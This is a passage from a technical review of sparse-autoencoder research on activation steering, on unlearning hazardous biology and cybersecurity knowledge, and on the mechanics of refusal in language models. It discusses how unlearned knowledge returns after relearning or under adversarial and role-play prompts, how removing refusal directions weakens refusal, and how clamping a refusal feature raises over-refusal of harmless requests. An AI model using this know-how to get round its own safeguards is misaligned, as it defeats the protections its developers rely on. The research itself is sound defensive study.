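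Steering also did more damage on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers built their vectors from English text and tested them on the smaller model in four other languages. With the method that uses the difference between average activations, the concept appeared about as often as in English, but relevance fell by 0.61 points instead of 0.27. The same happened, to varying degrees, with 11 of 13 methods. An engineer who checks only whether the concept appears would miss this damage.

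These results don't identify a mechanism. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model, and adding a large vector to the activations could disturb much of the later computation, whether the connections are excitatory or inhibitory.

### Predicting which features will move

If an engineer could predict which later features a dose will change, side effects would be less of a problem. For a small dose, Duan gives the approximation

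change in feature *j* ≈ *α* × (*gⱼ* · *d*),

where *d* is the steered direction and *gⱼ* lists how quickly feature *j* changes with each activation. The formula includes indirect paths and both signs of link, because *gⱼ* describes the combined effect of everything between the steered layer and feature *j*.

In the worked example, this rate is 1 when the dose is zero, so the formula predicts a change of +2 for a dose of +2 and −1 for a dose of −1. The actual changes are +1.28 and −0.52. The formula is exact until the inhibitor or the target reaches its floor. It also predicts no change for any SAE feature that is initially silent, including those that a larger dose would release from inhibition.

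Duan uses the formula only as motivation and bases the predictions on statistics that take little computation, such as how much a feature's direction overlaps with others and how strongly it acts on the output. The predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features correlated at 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the features that Duan expected to disturb few others did disturb about a quarter fewer, relative to the size of their effect, than those expected to disturb many.

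Overlap with other features was the most useful statistic in GPT-2 Small, while the strength of the direct effect on the output was the most useful in Llama. Duan counted every later feature that changed by more than 0.05, whether it rose or fell, so the results don't show how much of the disturbance was inhibitory.

Overlap between two feature directions can look like a connection between the features. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds about 3 units of the other at the point of intervention. If the similarity is negative, the second feature falls. In the triangle of three features from Elhage and colleagues, adding 1 unit of A lowers the readings for B and C by 0.5 each, before any later feature has responded.

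Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found signs that overlap between features can help steering. They measured the smallest dose of each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbors tended to need smaller doses, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues suggest that the dose also activates the neighbors, which push in the same direction if they have a similar meaning, but they didn't measure the neighbors' activity or the side effects. In GPT-2 Small, features with many close neighbors disturbed more of the network, so the features that need the smallest doses may also be the least precise.

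### Comparing positive and negative doses

Several studies have steered models in both directions, though none to look for inhibition. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models between English and another language. In all eight combinations of model and language it tested, a larger share of settings successfully switched the model toward English than away from it. With Spanish, the share was 45% toward English and 23% away from it in one model, and 36% and 20% in another. Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no such consistent difference.

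These models evidently favor English. They may inhibit other languages, or English may simply start with higher scores, so that a smaller change is enough to produce it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it recorded only the language of the output.

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) tested steering on a model captioning a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Without steering, 91.7% of captions mentioned a duck. Steering toward the duck changed nothing, because the behavior was already near its ceiling, but steering toward the rabbit produced rabbit captions 33.3% of the time. On another drawing, which can look like a young or an old woman, steering didn't work in either direction at any strength. The captions described hair and hats in more detail without settling the woman's age.

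Other directions had opposite effects at positive and negative doses. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied models that receive conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. A positive dose of one direction favored the system's instruction, and a negative dose favored the user's. At a dose of +5, one answer came out in the future tense instead of the present. It still passed the automatic check, which tested only for the absence of the past tense, so a simple check can miss the point at which steering starts to go wrong.

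Yang and colleagues compared steering in both directions for a side effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some small positive doses improved the smaller model's score, but the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the directions. They conclude that the steered concepts are entangled with the abilities the test measures, because a generic disturbance would have the same effect in both directions. This conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show whether inhibition is involved, because a straight-line response would also give a gain in one direction and a loss in the other.

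Khan and colleagues measured dose thresholds only for positive doses and left negative ones to future work. They noticed that some features in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B reduced refusals sharply at −20, although no dose up to +20 raised refusals by ten points. This difference might reflect an inhibitor, but a dose of −20 may have damaged the text so much that their keyword search found no refusals.

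None of these studies traced the signs of the links between the steered feature and the behavior, and neither did Kendiukhov when steering Geneformer. The clearest case of steering through an inhibitory link remains the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers identified the link before they intervened.

Comparing doses would not reveal some kinds of inhibition, such as the nearly proportional corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. If a later layer cancels 30% of whatever an engineer adds, doses of +1 and −1 have effects of +0.7 and −0.7. The effect is still symmetric and proportional to the dose, so the only sign of inhibition is that steering is weaker than it would be without the cancellation. Researchers would have to hold the later layer at its normal output while steering to detect this, much as Gong and colleagues held the backup heads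 fixed in GPT-2 Small.

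## Unlearning by switching features off

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or the details of dangerous viruses, from a trained model and keep everything else. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning. In RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which most later work uses for comparison, they train the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a random direction and its activations on ordinary text barely change. RMU lowers scores on hazardous questions, but it doesn't show which parts of the model held the knowledge.

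With an SAE, an engineer can instead look for the features that respond to the unwanted topic and switch them off. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on hazardous biology in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Setting a feature to zero had almost no effect, so they had to push the features well below zero, to values the features never take on their own.

### Zeroing a feature and clamping it below zero

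The test questions came from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark that uses four-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answers. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google.

Their case study used a feature halfway through this model that responds to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. They gave the model a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and replaced the feature's activation with a fixed value wherever the feature was active. The model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 when the value was zero, and little had changed at −5. That probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with a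 probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't drop at any value down to −30.

Zeroing a feature with activation *f* and direction *v* subtracts its contribution, *f* × *v*. Clamping it to −*c* subtracts (*f* + *c*) × *v*. If *f* is 5 and *c* is 20, the clamp subtracts 25 units of *v*. The first 5 remove the feature's contribution, and the other 20 add a signal in the opposite direction. The feature now inhibits whatever it used to excite and excites whatever it used to inhibit.

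Some made-up numbers show how this could produce the pattern in the bat question. Suppose the right answer's score is *f* + 15 points higher than a wrong answer's, and the feature normally supplies 5 points of a 20-point lead. Suppose also that the feature has a negative weight to a later feature, *m* = ReLU(−0.3*f* − 2).

| Value of *f* | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | *m* |
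|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (normal) | 20 | above 0.99 | 0 |
| 0 | 15 | above 0.99 | 0 |
| −5 | 10 | above 0.99 | 0 |
| −10 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −15 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| −20 | −5 | below 0.01 | 4 |

Zeroing the feature reduces the right answer's lead by a quarter, but this doesn't show up in the probability. The real response was probably less linear than this one, since the scores behind the probabilities also began to shift only at around −10. Later components may also have compensated for some of the loss (self-repair).

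The column for *m* shows how an unlearning experiment can be misread. The feature has an inhibitory link to *m*, but zeroing the feature doesn't activate *m*, because nothing else is exciting *m* on this input. The clamp does activate *m*, because a negative signal through a negative weight gives *m* a positive input. An engineer who saw *m* switch on might wrongly conclude that the feature had been keeping it off.

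A large enough push in any direction might spoil a model's answers. To test this, Farrell and colleagues intervened when the biology features were active, but clamped randomly chosen features instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, a newer model, clamping random features produced much less unlearning and did more damage to ordinary text, so the biology directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked about as well as the biology directions. The unlearning in that model may therefore have been a general disruption triggered by biology questions.

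Clamping 10 to 20 features together in gemma-2-2b-it lowered the biology scores about as far as RMU could. It reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve substantially before the approach could match fine-tuning.

Zeroing features is sometimes useful. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four models on invented author biographies and then tried to remove one author at a time. They scaled down the 50 to 500 features most specific to that author, reducing the most specific ones to about 2% of their normal activation and making none negative. With the largest dictionaries, the loss on the chosen author rose two to six times as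 much as the loss on the others, depending on the model.

This is consistent with the earlier result, because loss responds to small changes in probability, whereas a multiple-choice score changes only when another answer becomes more probable than the right one. The measure is also a ratio, so a rise of 0.06 against 0.01 gives the same value as a rise of 6 against 1.

Hatua and colleagues link the side effects to features that are active on both the chosen author's text and other authors' text. As they enlarged the dictionary for GPT-2 Large from about 4,000 features to 64,000, the overlap between the two sets of active features fell from 0.90 to 0.47, and the ratio of the losses rose from 1.1 to 5.5. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap stayed high and larger dictionaries didn't help.

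### Clamping only on relevant inputs

A clamp does harm when its features are active on harmless text. Later methods therefore try to restrict when it applies.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of conditional clamping on Gemma-2-2B in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. The first clamps the biology features only when they exceed a small threshold. It cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.6% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. The second version instead clamps a different feature, whose label relates to refusal, to −500 when any of the biology features passes the threshold. This reduced accuracy further, to 27.2% on the hazardous questions and 53.5% on the unrelated ones. RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 31.5% with no loss elsewhere.

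In the second version, the biology features keep their normal values, so the drop in accuracy can't come from removing what they contribute. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked this model and the RMU model with adversarial text, both produced gibberish. Both methods seem to work at least partly by disrupting the model whenever the topic comes up.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic SAE Guardrails. The method measures the share of tokens in the whole prompt on which any of the chosen features is active, and intervenes only if this share is higher than in about 95% of ordinary texts. It then sets the features to a large negative value on every token, including those where they were inactive. Zeroing the features would change nothing on those inactive tokens, so the clamp's entire effect there comes from the signal it adds.

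For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated questions. They tested gemma-2-2b-it only on questions it had answered correctly with the answer choices in every order, so the original model scores 100% by design.

| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | Unrelated questions (%) | Chat quality (out of 10) |
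|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

Without the check on the prompt, strong clamps applied wherever the features were active still removed the hazardous knowledge, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell. Much of the improvement therefore comes from leaving ordinary prompts alone. That is useful in practice, but it gives little evidence about whether the clamp removes knowledge more cleanly when it does act.

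Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, go further and leave the activations unaltered. They train a simple detector on SAE features, and when it fires, the system answers "I don't know". The system therefore reveals forbidden knowledge only when the detector misses it, and withholds harmless answers only when the detector fires by mistake. On hazardous cybersecurity questions, the method lowered accuracy well below the level reached by RMU and other fine-tuning methods, while general knowledge stayed within 1% of the original. They call this access control, which is accurate because the model behind the detector is unchanged.

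### Writing the change into the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a detector or a clamp. Several teams have therefore used SAE features to guide permanent changes to the weights.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to make chosen features less active on text about the unwanted topic, while keeping the model's activations on harmless text from the same field close to their original values. The table compares it with RMU and another fine-tuning method, ELM, on removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. Fluency is scored from 0 to 2 on text about biology, including harmless topics.

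| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | Ordinary biology (%) | General knowledge (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered the model's score on ordinary biology by less than 3 points, compared with 9 for RMU. A test on history and geography wouldn't show this difference. CRISP still reduced the model's fluency on the subject by more than a third. Its advantage over RMU was smaller on cybersecurity.

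CRISP rewards an inactive feature equally whether nothing excites it or inhibition outweighs the excitation. Low feature activations after training therefore don't show whether the model has stopped computing the hazardous concept or still computes it and then cancels it before the SAE's layer.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that deliberately adds inhibition to a model. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. PISCES uses an SAE to break these vectors into features. Where a feature for the unwanted concept is strong, PISCES replaces its value with a negative one and rebuilds the vector, which puts a negative clamp in the weights. For example, a neuron that used to promote Harry Potter then suppresses it whenever the neuron is positively active.

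On Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to 14.3% of its original level, compared with 21.8% for RMU. It also preserved more of the original accuracy on similar subjects (84.1% against 77.2%) and on general knowledge (97.2% against 92.3%). *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared methods on eight concepts and found that no method consistently removed the most knowledge. On open-ended questions, accuracy was lowest after CRISP in Gemma (2.5%) and after RMU in Llama (4.8%). After PISCES, it was 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama.

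Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, still fine-tune the model but use SAE features to choose the directions for training. Training pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards directions largely unrelated to it, and a penalty discourages weight changes outside the directions related to the topic. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 3.22% lower than with RMU. When the questions were disguised, for example as role-play, accuracy was 2.83% lower than with RMU and 13.59% lower than with runtime clamping. A clamp acts only if its features respond to the prompt, so disguised wording may not trigger it.

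### Removing objects from image models

Negative signals can visibly damage the output of image generators. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined SAeUron and SAEmnesia, which remove an object such as a horse by multiplying its features by a negative number. At typical strengths, about half of the edited activations had sizes outside the model's normal range. An automated judge found artifacts, such as gray blotches, in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% for the unedited model.

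Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to locate the object. They replaced the activations at the object's positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image.

| Method | Object removed (%) | Other objects intact (%) | Styles intact (%) | Images with artifacts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | not measured |
| SalUn (changes selected weights) | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | not measured |
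| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |

Replacement removed slightly fewer objects but did much less damage. The automated judge may have undercounted artifacts, since people saw them in 90.7% of a subset of SAEmnesia's images, compared with the judge's 39.5%. SAE methods did better than some weight-changing methods and worse than others.

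Reducing a contribution to zero can be enough in an image classifier. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the last layer of a trained classifier permanently, by multiplying each weight by

max(0, 1 − *α*|*c*|),

where *c* is how strongly the chosen feature involves the unit behind that weight, and *α* sets the strength. The multiplier can't go below zero, so the edit can weaken or delete a connection but never reverse it. In ResNet-18, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and changed the other nine classes little. The same approach worked in a vision transformer. Flovik didn't compare it with unlearning by fine-tuning, though two other editing methods gave similar results.

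Setting the feature to zero is probably enough here because each class depends largely on one feature, and there are no later layers to restore the prediction. The edit also weakens every unit the feature involves, so it removes more than the feature's own contribution.

### Erased or held down

No study here shows that a language model has lost the knowledge altogether, and much of the evidence suggests the knowledge is only suppressed. Runtime clamps suppress it by design. Farrell and colleagues note that their method never changes the weights, so the original knowledge is still in them.

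Permanent edits could in principle erase knowledge, but tests of them are discouraging. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave edited models further training meant to bring the erased concepts back. Gemma recovered to 51.5% of its original accuracy after being edited with PISCES and to 79.4% after RMU, while Llama recovered to 65.4% after PISCES. PISCES still offered the best combination of resistance to this retraining and precision that they found. Ashuach and colleagues also acknowledge that information may remain after CRISP.

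Unlearning by fine-tuning has the same problem. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, an RMU model trained further on the hazardous questions eventually scored higher than the original model given the same training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) says earlier work found that substantial information may stay in the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some of the forgotten information and concluded that unlearning may be closer to suppression than removal. So when an SAE method matches or beats RMU, both may only be making the knowledge harder to reach.

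Fast relearning is weaker evidence that a model retained a fact if the training data contain the answer, since a model can quickly learn a short fact it never knew. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a model. It came back almost at once when they trained the model on the secret itself, but not when they trained it on other text from the same domain. However, a probe could still detect the secret's trace in the edited model with a perfect score, which is better evidence that something remained. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data brought back forgotten content. The method that suppressed this content earliest in training was especially vulnerable to its return.

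The choice of test also affects how complete the forgetting looks. Dynamic SAE Guardrails reduced a model's measured knowledge of a set of news articles by 98.5%, but reduced its word-for-word recall of them by only 44.2%. In image generators, SAEmnesia removed the object 97.6% of the time with ordinary prompts and 57.5% with adversarial ones.

Some results are evidence that a safeguard is robust, but not evidence about the knowledge behind it. Li and colleagues' detector lost less than 1% of its effect under three kinds of attack, and Muhamed and colleagues' clamp slowed relearning when they applied it again after the extra training. In both tests, the part that blocks the answers was still in place.

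### Looking for released features

Kendiukhov's ablations in single-cell models made some later features more active, as one would expect if the removed features had been inhibiting them. None of the language-model unlearning experiments described above reports which later features became more or less active, and Farrell and colleagues listed this as a question for future work.

The one reported case comes from SALVE. Flovik found a feature for tower-like shapes that the classifier uses for both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which have other recognizable features. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it lowered that accuracy. Flovik concludes that the tower feature was inhibiting the chain saw class.

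That is plausible, but accuracy alone can't establish it. Suppose the classifier scores a photo of a chain saw at 2 for "chain saw" and 2.5 for "petrol pump". Deleting a negative connection worth −1 to "chain saw" raises that score to 3 and makes the answer correct. But deleting a positive connection worth +1 to "petrol pump" also makes the answer correct, by lowering that score to 1.5 without removing any inhibition. The scores before the softmax would show which happened.

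The bat question is similar. The wrong answer's own score rose as the clamp became more negative, but zeroing the feature had produced no noticeable change. If the feature had been suppressing the wrong answer to any great extent, the score should have started rising at zero, so the later rise is probably not a release from inhibition.

The usual checks for side effects would also miss many cases of release. Farrell and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues tested unrelated knowledge only on questions the original model always got right, so the scores could fall but never rise. Four measurements would give a clearer answer:

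- **Later features after zeroing.** Researchers would record each later feature's pre-activation with the source at its normal value and at zero, then repeat this with negative clamps. A feature that rises at zero is a candidate for release. One that rises only under the clamp may be responding to the added signal.
- **Overlap at the point of intervention.** As with steering, part of a rise may come directly from overlapping directions. Researchers would need to subtract this part before attributing the rest to the network.
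- **Related topics, including questions the model used to get wrong.** If the deleted feature was inhibiting neighboring knowledge, some of these answers should improve. A score for each topic would also show gains that an overall average hides.
- **Joint and single ablations.** These should use scores from before the softmax, because probabilities near 1 conceal large changes.

The last of these could also help explain why zeroing did so little. Suppose features *a* and *b* both add their values to the right answer's score, and *a* also inhibits *b*, so that *b* = ReLU(2 − *a*). When *a* is 1, *b* is 1 and the score is 2. Zeroing *a* raises *b* to 2 and leaves the score unchanged. Zeroing *b* alone lowers the score by 1, and zeroing both lowers it by 2. Farrell and colleagues' result at zero is equally compatible with this release from inhibition and with a feature that provided only a small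 part of the evidence for the answer. If release were the cause, *b* would rise when *a* was zeroed, and in this example, holding *b* at its normal value while zeroing *a* would lower the score by 1.

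## Strengthening and removing refusal

Refusal training has a narrower aim than unlearning. Developers train a chat model to decline harmful requests, whether or not it could answer them. If a refusal works by inhibiting the answer, the model retains the ability to give that answer, and strengthening the refusal might also suppress other abilities.

Researchers have traced much of the route from a harmful request to a refusal. Most of the links they found along it are excitatory.

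### From recognizing harm to refusing

The Anthropic study that found the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also describes a chain of features that leads the model to refuse harmful requests. Some features respond to mentions of a particular danger, such as backdoors in software, in any kind of text. These excite more general features for harmful requests, which are active mainly when a user asks for something harmful and which excite others that produce a refusal. For example, the model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them creates a toxic gas.

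Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that a model learns concepts of many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training links these concepts together to trigger refusals.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the link from harm to refusal in two open models. They classed features as refusal features if they mattered for refusing every kind of harmful request, and as harm features if they mattered for only some kinds. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The paper calls these figures suppression rates, but the link is excitatory, because refusal activity fell when the harm features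 were suppressed. Most of the links that Kendiukhov labelled inhibitory are also excitatory.

Recognizing harm and refusing are separate enough that one can change without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two apart, they added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. When the instruction was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, which shows that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless.

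Some wrongful refusals seem to start earlier in the chain. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) found that, for a prompt about hugging, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on whether the model refused. *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, April 2025) describes a harmless question about detecting a bomb, with "bomb" spelled unusually. Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives. In a similar prompt, features for the word "bomb" excited the harmful-request features directly, without any features for making a bomb. This can't be the full explanation, since one of those "bomb" features was more active on an ordinary question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. Much of the remaining input came through the error term, so the cause is still unknown.

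### Where inhibition has been shown

The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows the clearest inhibitory link, though it presents its results as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model wasn't consistently picking the wrong answer. Yet in about 93% of cases, its "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

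The problem lay in the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward. How strongly a head attends to an earlier position depends on pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier one, which can raise or lower the attention score. A refusal feature at the current position and harm features at the earlier one formed a strongly negative pair, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs.

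A made-up example shows how this could hide an answer. Suppose the attention score for an option is 3*c* − 4*hr*, where *c* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one, *h* is how harmful the option appears, and *r* is the activity of the refusal feature. When the intent is harmful, let *h* be 1 for the right option and 0.1 for the wrong one.

| Situation | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
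| No harmful intent (*r* = 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful intent (*r* = 1) | −1 | −0.4 |
| Harmful intent, refusal feature off | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful intent, wrong option equally harmful | −1 | −4 |
| Harmful intent, right option harmless | 3 | −0.4 |

On the simple account, all three changes in the lower rows should restore the right answer. Weakening the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and making the wrong option appear more harmful brought it to 81%. But making the right option appear less harmful didn't work consistently, perhaps because the model represents harm across many features. The simple account is therefore incomplete, though the first result is good evidence that the refusal feature matters.

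Inhibition can also act on refusal itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that some attention heads suppress refusal and that switching them off partly restores it. In the default "can't answer" circuit, features for known entities likewise inhibit the features that make the model decline.

In a less certain case, Prakash and colleagues found refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed (discussed in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). By the causal definition, the earlier features inhibit the dormant ones, but the finding doesn't show whether the link is direct.

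None of these studies shows refusal features switching off the features that represent an answer's content. Even in the multiple-choice experiment, the refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. The refusal feature kept the model from using the answer, but the model still represented it.

### One direction or several

The view that refusal depends on a single direction goes back to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Researchers have found that removing a direction from a model's activations can weaken refusal. Adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

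Later work found more than one such direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions that form a cone can control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

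But the directions had almost the same effect when Joad and colleagues strengthened them. They tested three models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, chosen so that each model handled half of each kind correctly before steering. Steering along most of the directions pushed refusal rates for both kinds of request close to 100%. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5%, because the models gained about as many correct refusals as they lost correct answers.

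Different steering directions can have the same effect on refusal if they share the component that affects it. Suppose the chance of refusal depends on one coordinate of the activations, and the wording depends on another. The directions (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, but adding 10 times either one raises the first coordinate by 8.7. The second coordinate rises by 5 with the first direction and falls by 5 with the second, so the model refuses equally often but in different words.

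This is close to what Joad and colleagues observed. One direction produced refusals about safety or the law, while another produced reminders that the model isn't human. Their SAE analysis found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few kinds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar effect on questions about the model itself. Adding a direction for harmful content raised the number of safety-related words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, but the model still refused. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), directions for lack of knowledge and for safety both increased refusals, and each changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

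Refusal vectors that have the same effect also seem to produce it through largely the same circuits. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors produced by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Roughly a tenth of the model's connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Cheng and colleagues scored each connection by how far it moved the output towards the steered response. Both excitatory connections and connections that inhibit an opposing component can do this, so the scores don't show how much of the circuit is inhibitory.

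They also found that keeping all attention scores at their normal values reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%. The inhibition in Anthropic's multiple-choice experiment works through attention scores, so this mechanism is probably not the main way steering produces ordinary refusals.

The newest evidence suggests that the number of directions needed to control refusal reliably depends on the kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that, in both models they tested, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and adding more hardly helped. Several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as when the prompt tells the model to refuse everything, even five directions weren't enough. But the safety directions came from comparing requests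 and the general ones from comparing responses, which might account for some of the difference.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) disrupted a refusal circuit and then restored a single coordinate, which recovered 94% of the lost refusal score. The paper doesn't claim that all refusal is one-dimensional. Models that reason in writing before they answer are a likely exception. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in these models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so changing only the activations is less effective.

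For safety refusals in ordinary chat models, whether the model refuses seems to depend on roughly one quantity, which many directions can change. Its reasons for refusing and the wording of the refusal depend on more than one quantity.

### What strengthening refusal cost

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model safer by clamping one refusal feature to a high value. They chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests in a sample from WildGuard, one of their test sets. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. All figures in the table are percentages.

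| Measure | Original | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
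| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

The clamp made the model refuse more without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 52 points without the clamp, 50 with the clamp at 10 and 28 with the clamp at 12. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals by 5 points on harmful requests and 28 points on harmless ones.

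The loss of general ability is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the three general tests, so the model was getting the questions wrong, not declining them. On MMLU, a four-option test, the model chose C far more often than any other answer. The loss also grew faster than the clamp value, rising from 10 points to 33 on MMLU when the clamp went from 10 to 12.

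Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80% on WildGuard and wrongful refusals from 3% to 12%, while the arithmetic score fell from 79% to 61%.

### Was inhibition the cause?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't test inhibition or any other mechanism, and they call their observations "entirely phenomenological". Their experiments do rule out poor reconstruction as the cause of the losses, because they put back the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

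They also clamped a feature for Western philosophy. The model then brought up philosophy in unrelated answers, and its test scores could fall even more than with the refusal feature. The damage therefore doesn't seem to depend on a conflict between safety and ability. This result also counts against explaining the losses by the attention mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In any case, that mechanism needs harm features to be active, and few arithmetic problems would activate them.

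*Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a more general explanation, which is that a strong clamp pushes activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle. This would explain both the damage from the philosophy feature and the sharp drop at the higher clamp value. Overlap between features may also contribute, but *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that it can't explain most side effects. In that study, which steered three models along directions for 67 behaviors, the similarity between directions accounted for at most 23% of the effects that steering one behavior had on another.

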